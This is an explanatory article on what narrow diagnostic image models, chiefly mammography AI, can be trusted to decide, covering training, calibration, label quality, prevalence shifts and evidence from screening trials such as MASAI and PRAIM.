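# Pattern recognition and understanding in medical AI: what narrow diagnostic models can be trusted to decide

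## How an image model turns a scan into a score, and the steps from score to treatment

A medical image model is a computer program that takes an image of part of the body and returns a number, called a score. The image may be a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), a chest X-ray, a photograph of the retina or a slide of stained tissue. Most models in clinical use are narrow, meaning that developers train each one to detect one or a few findings in one kind of image. A narrow diagnostic model's score is high when the image resembles earlier images from people with the disease and low when it does not.

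These models match or outperform specialists on some detection tasks. Whether a score should also settle a consequential decision, such as surgery or chemotherapy, depends on how the model produces the score and how much else has to happen between the score and the treatment.

### From a mammogram to a treatment

Breast screening is a useful example because programmes count what happens at each step. In the German national programme, a radiographer takes two images of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist. If the suspicion persists, the programme recalls the woman for more imaging, such as ultrasound or magnified views. Some recalled women then have a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a sample of tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope.

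*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women through this sequence at 12 sites, where radiologists could choose to read with an AI system. Out of every 1,000 women, radiologists recalled 41.9, of whom 10.4 had a biopsy and 6.2 were diagnosed with breast cancer. So about six in seven recalled women did not have cancer.

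A diagnosis leaves most of the treatment decision open. The table lists every step from scan to treatment and who or what usually supplies it.

| Step | Question | Usual source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score | How closely does this image resemble images labelled as cancer? | Narrow diagnostic model |
| Call | Is that enough to recall the woman? | A radiologist, or a cut-off that people have set for the model |
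| Biopsy | Is there something to sample, and where? | Radiologist, after further imaging |
| Diagnosis | What is the tissue? | Pathologist |
| Prognosis | How is this patient likely to fare? | Doctors, from the type, size and spread of the tumour and from other tests |
| Expected effect of treatment | How much better would she fare with the treatment than without it? | Mostly clinical trials |
| Choice | Which risks and burdens will she accept? | The patient, with her doctors |
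| Action | Surgery, drugs, radiotherapy or waiting | The treating team |

A narrow diagnostic model for mammograms performs the first step and, once someone has set a cut-off, the second. Researchers have built other image models for some of the later steps, but those models need different data. Estimating a treatment effect, for instance, requires data on how similar patients fare with and without the treatment, which a collection of mammograms labelled "cancer" or "no cancer" does not contain.

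Pattern recognition here means, roughly, assigning a label or a probability to a new image based on regularities in earlier labelled images. Understanding means, again roughly, grasping what the finding is, how it arose and what would happen to the patient under different courses of action, including in cases unlike the earlier ones.

### Training

In *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, Wu, Phang and colleagues (2019) described in unusual detail how they trained a mammography model at New York University. The model is old by the field's standards, but the main ingredients have stayed the same.

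Training begins with labelled images. The New York group collected 229,426 screening exams from 141,473 patients, about a million images in all, and labelled each breast for whether it had a malignant finding and, separately, whether it had a benign one.

The images then pass through a network that extracts features. Each mammogram image is a grid of brightness values, here roughly 2,700 by 1,900. A convolutional neural network slides small numerical filters over the grid, then slides further filters over the results, layer after layer. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger arrangements. The filters consist of adjustable numbers, called weights, whose values are set by training, whereas engineers designed the features by hand in the detection software of the 2000s. The New York network had about 6.1 million weights. It reduced each of the four views to a list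 of 256 numbers, joined the lists for the left and right breast so that asymmetries could affect the result, and turned the joined lists into four probabilities, one for each label.

At the start these probabilities are poor. A formula called the loss measures how poor, and the usual choice for yes-or-no labels is cross-entropy. If y is the label (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer) and p is the score, then

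loss = −[ y · ln(p) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p) ]

Only one of the two terms applies to each woman. If she has cancer, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the model's score. That is 0.11 for a score of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one.

Finally, the computer adjusts the weights. For each one, it works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a very small step in the direction that lowers it. Wu and colleagues repeated this with four exams at a time and stopped once 20 further passes had brought no improvement on a separate set of exams. Training the simpler version of their model took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

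### Why the score approximates a probability

The loss pulls the score towards a probability. Suppose that one in ten of the images that yield the same features comes from a woman with cancer. The network has to give all these images the same score p, so its average loss on them is −0.1 · ln(p) − 0.9 · ln(1 − p). A score of 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.69, a score of 0.01 gives 0.47, and a score of 0.1 gives 0.33, the lowest possible. For a general share q of cancers, the slope of the average loss is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only where p = q. The model with the lowest loss is therefore the one whose score for each kind of image equals the actual frequency of the label among such images. This frequency is P(label | image), the probability of the label given the image.

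Statisticians call a loss with this property "proper". *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) relies on the same result for any number of classes, provided the model can represent the true probabilities.

That condition is demanding because, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, a real network has limited capacity and its training algorithm finds only an approximate, local minimum. They construct a small example in which logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, minimises cross-entropy and still produces badly wrong probabilities. They also show that a model's probabilities are nearly right whenever no simple, smooth adjustment of the finished scores would lower the loss by much. They suspect that large, well-trained networks often pass this test, since a few more layers could make any worthwhile adjustment.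 In their account, earlier image classifiers failed it because engineers trained them to fit small datasets perfectly, and a low loss on the training images did not carry over to new ones.

Many medical models are probably closer to the earlier situation. The 30 public image collections assembled in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) range from 1,200 to 121,583 images, which is small by the standards of modern machine learning. Commercial systems also do not always present a probability. According to *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*, mammography tools commonly report a score from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 100. A 70 on such a scale can't be assumed to mean a 70% chance of cancer unless someone has checked the scale against outcomes.

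The probability also holds only for the training population, and this qualification matters more in practice. Only about 2.5% of the New York exams had led to a biopsy, so a network shown the exams in their natural proportions would have seen very few cancers. To speed up training, Wu and colleagues showed the network all 4,844 biopsied exams in the training set in every pass, along with an equal number of randomly chosen exams without a biopsy. This is sensible, but the loss is then lowest for probabilities that are right for a population in which half the women have had a biopsy, far more than in any screening programme.

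### What the labels contain

A model trained in this way estimates the label, which is only as accurate as the procedure used to assign it. Breast cancer labels come from three main sources.

A biopsy gives the most reliable label, but doctors biopsy few women, and only those with findings that already look suspicious. For everyone else, the label comes from later follow-up (no cancer appeared within some period) or from a radiologist's reading of the images. The New York group used all three sources to some degree. They took labels from pathology reports for exams with a biopsy within 120 days and labelled every other exam as free of findings. They first trained the network on radiologists' suspicion ratings, which existed for every exam.

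The source of the labels affects what the model can learn. If the label is a radiologist's opinion, the loss falls whenever the score agrees with the radiologist, even when the radiologist is wrong. If the label is based on 120 days without a biopsy, a woman whose tumour was found a year later counts as healthy, and training penalises a high score even though the scan may show the tumour's first visible trace. Biopsy labels may describe something the image does not show. When radiologists reviewed the biopsied New York exams with the pathology reports, they could not see the biopsied lesion on the mammogram in about 32.8% of them; ultrasound or MRI had found it.

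Labels for benign findings were even noisier, since one radiologist may order a biopsy of a harmless-looking lump when another would not. Wu and colleagues suggest that this noise, and the larger share of benign lesions that are invisible on mammograms, explain why their model performed worse on benign findings. More detailed labels helped the model separate malignant from non-malignant breasts. When radiologists outlined the lesions and a second network learned from the outlines, the model's AUC for this task rose from 0.840 to 0.895, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

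How good a finished model appears to be also depends on the labels. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on the mammograms of 115,973 women in the British screening service. The system flagged 91.3% of the cancers that the screening round itself found. Kelly's team, several of whom work for Google, used a harder standard for their main analysis, counting any cancer found within 39 months. That added 336 interval cancers (cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round) and 789 found at the following round to the 876 that screening had caught. By this standard, the system flagged 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader flagged 43.7%.

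Neither percentage is the true one. The short follow-up makes everyone's results look better because it leaves out most of the missed cancers. The long one includes some tumours that may have been invisible, or absent, on the day of the scan. Figures from different studies are comparable only if the follow-up is similar, which it often is not. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, required at least 12 months of cancer-free follow-up for a negative label, much less than 39 months.

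Even a correct biopsy label records only whether the tissue is cancerous, not whether the cancer would have caused harm. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* lists the detection of such cancers, called overdiagnosis, among the harms of screening because it can lead to unnecessary treatment. A model trained on the label "cancer" is not trained to distinguish these cancers from harmful ones.

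### Measuring accuracy

A screening programme needs a yes-or-no result, so somebody picks a threshold, the score above which a case counts as positive. Two common measures depend directly on that threshold: sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the model classifies as positive, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it classifies as negative. Ciurescu and colleagues combined nine studies of mammography models working without a radiologist and found a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%.

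These figures by themselves are nearly useless to a woman who has just received a positive call. She needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive calls that are true. Suppose 62 of 10,000 screened women have cancer, the rate of diagnosis in the German study. At the pooled sensitivity and specificity, the model finds 45 of them and also flags 7.6% of the 9,938 healthy women, or about 755. Only 45 of the 800 positive calls are right, so the positive predictive value is under 6%. In a clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 patients had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 733 true positives and 684 false positives, and the positive predictive value would be 52%.

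Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, reports this trade-off for Transpara, a commercial system that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The pooled proportion of false positives was 71.8% with the threshold at 3 and 10.8% with it at 9. False negatives rose from 0.02% to 0.12%, a sixfold increase in missed cancers. The increase looks small only because so few screened women have cancer.

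If the score is a trustworthy probability, there is a standard way to choose the threshold. Recall the woman when the expected cost of not recalling her, p times the cost of a missed cancer, exceeds the expected cost of recalling her, (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. The threshold is then

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed cancer)

A programme that regards one missed cancer as 49 times as bad as one needless recall should recall anyone whose probability of cancer is at least 2%. People have to choose the 49-to-1 ratio, because the images don't contain it, and a programme short of clinic appointments may well choose a different ratio from one with appointments to spare.

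The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Most studies report it, and because it doesn't depend on a particular threshold, it is useful for comparing systems that score on different scales. Ciurescu and colleagues urge readers to give it less weight than sensitivity and specificity, since it averages over thresholds that no programme would use, and two systems with the same AUC can behave differently at the threshold in use. The AUC also depends on who is in the test. The New York model's AUC was 0.895 among all screened women but 0.850 among those who had gone on to biopsy, because the second group excluded the obviously healthy women, who are easy to rank below women with cancer.

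Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all images with a score of 0.4, about 40% should come from people with the disease. Calibration is largely independent of the AUC. Halving every score from a calibrated model makes the probabilities wrong but leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. A model that assigns every woman the average risk of the population is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell one woman from another.

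Kelly and colleagues set the Google system's thresholds on data from about 2016, then ran it at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24 without influencing patients' care. The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, counting only cancers found promptly. But the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After two weeks the team raised the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. After seven years of changes in machines, patients and reading habits, the system still ranked cases well but its original thresholds were no longer suitable, a problem that the AUC alone would not have revealed.

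### When the disease is rarer

One cause of such trouble is a difference in prevalence, the share of people in a group who have the disease. A calibrated score depends on the prevalence in the population used for calibration. Suppose a model calibrated in a clinic where 10% of patients are ill gives an image a score of 50%. In a screening programme where 1% are ill, the probability of disease given the same image would be about 8%, assuming that the scans of ill people look the same in both settings, and likewise those of healthy people.

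The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance of being ill divided by the chance of being healthy.

1. In the clinic, the odds before anyone looks at the image are 10 to 90, or 1/9.
2. A score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 after the image. The image has therefore multiplied the odds by 9.
3. In the screening programme, the odds before the image are 1 to 99.
4. The same image multiplies them by 9 again, which gives 9/99, or 1/11.
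5. Odds of 1 to 11 are a probability of 1/12, about 8.3%.

Counting people gives the same result. Suppose the clinic has 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them ill, and 200 images score 50%, 100 from ill patients and 100 from healthy ones. Then one in ten ill patients and one in 90 healthy patients get that score. At the same rates, among 10,000 screened women, of whom 100 are ill, 10 ill women and 110 healthy women score 50%. So 10 of the 120 women with that score, or 8.3%, are ill.

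Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, state the general rule. If r is the score, π the old prevalence and π* the new one, the corrected score is

(π*/π) · r / [ (π*/π) · r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π)) · (1 − r) ]

With r = 0.5, π = 0.1 and π* = 0.01, the result is again 0.083. A doctor who reads the uncorrected 50% as the patient's risk overestimates that risk sixfold.

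The correction is easy, but Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 papers using the same public image collections as their study mentioned recalibration. In their experiments, the calibration of models developed on balanced data steadily worsened as the mix of cases in use became less balanced. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant, a popular fix, did not solve the problem. A correction based on the expected local prevalence kept calibration error close to zero, even when the prevalence estimate was somewhat off, and reduced the average penalty for the resulting decisions by 25%.

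Step 4 reuses the factor of 9, which assumes that ill patients produce such images as often in the screening programme as in the clinic, and that healthy patients do too. This assumption can fail in many ways. Tumours in women who come to a clinic with a lump tend to be larger than those found by screening. The New York training mix breaks the assumption for healthy patients because it contained far more biopsied benign lesions than a screening population does, so the formula would only partly correct its scores. Equipment also matters. In the British data, the Google system recalled 6.3% of women imaged on one manufacturer's older machine and 10.9% of those imaged on its newer one. A model may also rely on a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the disease in the training data without being a sign of it, and that may not accompany it at another hospital.

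*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* measured the effect of such differences by deliberately setting thresholds on unrepresentative groups of women. A mismatch in the make of the mammography machine changed the cancer detection rate by between −32% and +33%, and a mismatch in age changed it by up to +27%. A hospital therefore has to test the model on its own patients and machines, as well as know the local prevalence.

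### Marking, advising and acting alone

Software can use the same score in three ways. It can mark a spot on the image and leave the radiologist to judge its significance. It can also rate how suspicious the spot or the whole exam is, and a doctor takes that rating into account. Or its output can take effect without any clinician reviewing the case.

The industry calls these computer-aided detection, computer-aided diagnosis and autonomous AI. Vara, a Berlin company that sells mammography software, dates the marking tools to the early 2000s and acknowledges that they produced too many false alarms. Most current breast-imaging products advise the radiologist. Vara's own system did so in the German study, which several of the company's employees co-wrote, and radiologists read every exam and made the decisions. The system tagged clearly unsuspicious exams as normal in the radiologist's worklist.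 If the radiologist judged an exam unremarkable that the system had rated highly suspicious, it displayed an alert with the region outlined. Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 of 260,739 exams and accepted it in 1,077, and that 204 of the women concerned proved to have cancer.

A model's role depends more on how people use it than on the model itself, and some uses fall between the categories. In British screening, two people read each mammogram, and Kelly and colleagues examined what would happen if the Google system replaced the second reader. The system's reading would then count as one of the two. No one would check it when it agreed with the human reader's, and disagreements would go to a panel.

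The European Society of Breast Imaging currently recommends treating AI as an optional aid, whose findings the radiologist may overrule without explaining why in the report (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, *ESR Essentials*). The society cites a lack of evidence that AI improves patients' long-term outcomes. The company Vara has announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them, but it says screening programmes will not adopt the software immediately.

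## How well image models find disease compared with specialists

### Reader studies and a prediction

Most early comparisons between image models and specialists were reader studies, in which a model and a group of doctors judge the same stored images and researchers score both against known answers.

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, trained a Google model to recognise damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Its AUC was about 0.99 on two separate sets of photographs. They scored the model against the majority opinion of a panel of ophthalmologists, so the study could show that it agreed with eye doctors, but not that it found anything they missed or that patients kept more of their sight. Stored photographs also tend to be clear enough to grade. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep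 Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found that Google's system rejected about a fifth of the photographs taken in clinics in Thailand as too poor to grade.

In *Dermatologist-Level Classification of Skin Cancer with Deep Neural Networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) tested their model against a firmer standard, biopsy results. The model separated malignant from benign lesions about as well as 21 dermatologists did. But someone had already judged each lesion worth a biopsy, so the study could not show how well the model would perform on ordinary moles in the general public. The dermatologists also had only a picture of each lesion. In a clinic they could have felt it, asked how long it had been there and looked at the rest of the skin.

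*International Evaluation of an AI System for Breast Cancer Screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) came closer to practice by comparing a Google model's calls on old screening mammograms from Britain and the United States with what radiologists had decided at the time. The model had fewer false positives and false negatives than the American radiologists and slightly fewer of both than the first British readers. It also beat six radiologists in a separate reader study. The comparison is weakest for women whom only the model would have recalled, because they were not recalled at the time and nobody knew what a biopsy would have found. Kelly and colleagues' later British test of a Google system followed women for 39 months, which reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. Studies of old images also cannot show how radiologists behave when they see a model's output.

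In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do the job better in five to ten years, or by 2026 at the latest. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won't replace human workers* that Hinton has since told the New York Times he spoke too broadly. She also reports that US government statisticians expect employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations, even though 1,041 of the 1,357 AI devices the American regulator has approved are for radiology.

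The number of radiologists employed is weak evidence of how accurate image models are. Demand for scans has risen as populations age, and radiologists also examine patients and write reports. Hinton could therefore have been wrong about radiologists' jobs even if he was roughly right about some detection tasks.

The early results probably made the models look somewhat better than they were. Schiaffino and colleagues describe a review of 16 studies in which the models' pooled AUC on ordinary mammograms was 0.87 in reader studies, against 0.81 for the radiologists. The models did about as well as radiologists when compared with the decisions radiologists had made on consecutive women in real programmes. One likely reason for the difference is that radiologists in a reader study read an artificial set with far too many cancers, knowing that no patient depends on the result.

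Comparisons in real screening programmes are biased the other way, in favour of radiologists. In an Australian cohort listed by Ciurescu and colleagues, the model had an AUC of 0.83, while the radiologists who had read the same screening images had 0.93. But those radiologists also decided who had a biopsy, so a cancer they missed counted against them only if it was found later.

### The MASAI trial

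A randomised trial avoids much of this because it assigns each woman to a method by chance, and doctors follow up whatever that method flags. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first such trial of AI in mammography. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by Transpara, the commercial system that scores exams from 1 to 10.

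In the AI arm, one radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software labelled about the top 1% as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could see the score from the start but switched on the marks around suspicious spots only after their own reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, explain that they showed the score so that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms in groups with very little cancer and overlook less in high-risk groups.

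The detection and workload figures below come from that paper. The interval cancer rates, sensitivity and specificity come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
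| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI arm found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. In an interim report on the first 80,000 women, the increase in detection was 20%. Hernström's team suggest that radiologists learned to work with the software as the trial went on, though some of the difference could be due to chance.

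Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, which means they had not yet grown beyond the ducts or lobules where they began. Most of the additional invasive cancers measured 20 mm or less and had not reached the lymph nodes. The number of low-grade in situ cancers, which are the least likely to cause harm, did not increase.

### Why "non-inferior" does not mean "better"

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. The rate in the AI arm was 0.88 times the rate in the standard arm. News coverage presented this as a benefit. *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), a summary on the Science Media Centre Spain website, attributes a 12% reduction in interval cancers to AI.

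MASAI did not establish that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers. The researchers designed it as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at worst slightly worse than the old one, and they set "slightly" in advance at 20%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios compatible with the data, ran from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed because the upper end was below 1.20, but demonstrating a reduction would have required an upper end below 1. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of almost a fifth. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, accordingly calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant.

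The range is wide because interval cancers are rare. The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI arm and 93 in the other arm. By the standard sample-size calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of confirming a true fall of 12% would need about eleven times as many women as MASAI, or well over a million. Ciurescu and colleagues list randomised trials under way in Norway (150,000 women) and the United States (400,000). These would help, but even combined with MASAI they would probably not include enough women.

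A fall of about that size is still plausible. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women who later had an interval cancer. Three radiologists read these images mixed with normal ones, and in 31% of the cancer cases they agreed on a finding that warranted further tests. A commercial AI system gave 25% of the cancer cases a score of 50 or more out of 100. Roughly one in nine of the 119 women scored this high but had not been discussed by the original readers, so at that threshold the system could have added at most about that share of detections. About 13% of women without cancer also score that high and would have been flagged too.

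The gain in sensitivity is statistically clearer (p = 0.031) but easy to misread. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It was 80% in the AI arm (338 of 420) and 74% in the other (262 of 355). The two groups differed only by chance, so they should have contained about the same number of tumours. Doctors nevertheless diagnosed 65 more in the AI arm, which would presumably otherwise have been found at the next screening round or later or, in cases of overdiagnosis, never. If the AI arm had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from cancers that would otherwise have been found after the two years of follow-up, if at all, and only a little from avoiding interval cancers. Finding small invasive tumours earlier may well help the women concerned, but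 the trial has not yet shown that it does.

There are also limits to where the result applies. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that MASAI took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

MASAI tested Transpara together with radiologists, so it cannot show how the software would have performed without them to overrule it. At least one radiologist read each mammogram, and radiologists often disagreed with the software. Transpara gave 3,800 women a score of 10, and recalling all of them would have more than tripled the number of recalls. Radiologists were supposed to recall the 655 women with the extra-high label unless the alarm was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues credit the radiologists' decisions not to recall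 with keeping false positives low.

### A German programme where radiologists chose

PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, is more than four times the size of MASAI and covers 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. Its main result is similar. With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI support and 38.3 without it.

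PRAIM was not randomised, however, and its two groups differed in a way its designers had not foreseen. Radiologists could decide exam by exam whether to open the AI-supported viewer, and the worklist showed them which exams the AI had tagged as normal. Some read the normal-tagged exams quickly in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it let them zoom all four views at once and share notes with colleagues more easily. The standard group therefore ended up with more than its share of suspicious exams, which the study describes as "severe selection bias".

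Eisemann's team corrected for it by weighting the exams. They estimated how likely each exam was to be in the AI group from who read it and how the software had tagged it, and gave the most weight to exams that were about equally likely to be in either group. The correction makes a large difference. Before weighting, the AI group's detection rate was only slightly higher (6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000), and its recall rate was clearly higher (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000). The share of recalled women who had cancer was lower with AI before weighting (14.5% against 15.6%) but higher afterward (17.9% against 14.9%).

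The adjustment may well be right. A simulation supported the method, and a placebo analysis, which should have shown no effect, showed almost none. But the result depends on the team having identified everything that influenced the radiologists' choice, which a randomised trial does not need to assume. The extra cancers also differed in kind from MASAI's. More than half of the adjusted gain was in situ disease (1.4 against 0.8 per 1,000), and the gain in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance.

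Other programmes have compared their results before and after adopting AI. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Ciurescu and colleagues pool five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, and find a 22% increase in detection. They distrust this figure because it is larger and more precise than the 13% they get from pooling randomised and paired trials, as one would expect if the non-randomised groups differed from the start. That argument seems a little too strong, because the 13% averages MASAI with two studies that used AI in quite different roles, and MASAI's own increase of 29% is higher than the non-randomised figure. A better reason for caution is that nobody can rule out other explanations, such as new equipment or more experienced readers.

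### The software by itself

Prospective studies come closest to testing a model alone when the model and the radiologists read the same new mammograms independently. ScreenTrustCAD did this in Sweden with 55,581 women. Ciurescu and colleagues report that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and that AI alone found 2% fewer (ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), which met the study's standard for non-inferiority. The AI-alone result still involved human judgment, because exams that the AI flagged went to a meeting of two radiologists, who could see its output and decided whether to recall the woman.

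Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used the same arrangement in a German screening unit, with the same Transpara algorithm as MASAI. Among 15,356 women, the two radiologists and the software between them found 115 cancers. The software flagged 88.7% of these, an average radiologist 76.5% and the two radiologists together 91.3%. The software did better than one radiologist and about as well as two. All three percentages are higher than the true detection rates, because the 115 cancers exclude any that both the radiologists and the software missed.

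An average also doesn't show which cancers a reader misses. All nine invasive cancers that only the software caught were of a hormone-sensitive, slow-growing type. Four of the 13 cancers it missed were triple-negative, a fast-growing type that lacks the three receptors targeted by several breast cancer drugs. Lehnen and colleagues conclude that programmes need to keep human readers, but these numbers are too small to be strong evidence. The software flagged 8 of 12 triple-negative cancers and the average radiologist 10 of 12, a difference that chance could easily produce. In MASAI, the AI arm found more triple-negative cancers than the standard arm (16 against 6).

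The broadest estimate of how well models perform without a radiologist comes from a meta-analysis by Ciurescu and colleagues. Across 14 studies and 1.2 million exams, the pooled AUC was 0.890, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.858 to 0.915. They instead emphasize the wider 95% prediction interval, which runs from 0.731 to 0.960.

The confidence interval describes how well the studies pin down the average. A hospital considering a purchase isn't buying the average, and wants to know what AUC to expect in one new place. That depends on the uncertainty in the average and also on how much results vary from place to place. The calculation uses the logarithm of AUC / (1 − AUC), which keeps the answer between 0 and 1. On that scale the average is 2.09, the squared standard error of the average is about 0.018, and the variance between studies is 0.233. The prediction interval is

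2.09 ± 2.18 × √(0.233 + 0.018)

or about 1.00 to 3.18, which converts back to AUCs of 0.73 and 0.96. The factor 2.18 is the usual multiplier for 95% coverage with this many studies. Nearly all the width comes from the 0.233. Further studies would shrink the 0.018, but they would not make hospitals more alike.

The AUCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.96. A model with an AUC of 0.96 scores a randomly chosen woman with cancer below a randomly chosen healthy woman 4 times in 100, compared with 27 times in 100 for a model at 0.73, which few radiologists would want to use. Ciurescu and colleagues could not explain the spread by study design or year of publication. Four European cohorts were all close to 0.93, and six studies from outside Europe and North America averaged 0.84, but the studies also differed in vendor, software version and reading practice, so geography may explain little of the difference.

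They found no sign that reported accuracy improved between 2019 and 2025. A Norwegian comparison suggests part of the reason. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, ran an older and a newer version of Transpara on the same 117,709 exams. The update brought the software closer to the radiologists but did not make it better at catching cancers they had missed. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, and to 89 of the 200 interval cancers, compared with 90 for the older version.

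Ciurescu and colleagues also write that interval cancer results are still awaited from every trial they include. Their article appeared in September 2026, but their search ended on 31 December 2025, a few weeks before MASAI's interval cancer results came out.

### Colonoscopy

Outside breast screening, image models have been tested most thoroughly in colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the live video during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, names colonoscopy and mammography as the fields with the strongest evidence of benefit, because both have randomised trials. *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy* (Hassan, Spadaccini and colleagues, 2023) pooled 21 randomised trials of the colonoscopy software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 44.0%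 of patients when they used the software and 35.9% when they did not.

The trials give strong evidence that the software helps doctors find more polyps, but much weaker evidence that this helps prevent cancer. They showed no clear increase in detection of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer. Doctors using the software also removed more harmless polyps, about 0.5 per examination compared with 0.3 without it. A doctor can usually remove a polyp on the spot at fairly low risk, so a false alarm leads directly to a small unnecessary procedure. Breast cancer treatment is a far bigger step, and screening programmes require several checks before it begins.

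### What a recall is worth

MASAI shows why those checks are needed. In its AI arm, radiologists recalled about 21 of every 1,000 women, of whom 6.4 had cancer and about 14.6 did not.

6.4 / (6.4 + 14.6) ≈ 0.30

About 30% of recalled women had cancer, which was better than the 25.5% in the standard arm and the 14% to 18% in the German studies. Even with a specificity of 98.5%, most recalls were false alarms because cancer is so rare among screened women.

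The software's score is much less useful without a radiologist's judgement. In the Norwegian data, the newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 12,605 exams. Radiologists had found cancer at screening in 5.5% of these, and including interval cancers from the next two years raises the share to about 6%.

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but not enough. The software gave 655 women in MASAI's AI arm its strongest warning, the extra-high label. Even if that group had included all of the arm's roughly 420 cancers, counting interval cancers, which is far more than any real system would catch, about 235 of the women would have had no cancer diagnosed within two years.

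A recall alone is not enough evidence for surgery, because 772 of the women recalled in MASAI's AI arm did not have cancer. Further imaging rules out most false alarms, and a biopsy rules out the rest. Even after the extra imaging, more than a third of the women who had a biopsy in PRAIM's AI group did not have cancer.

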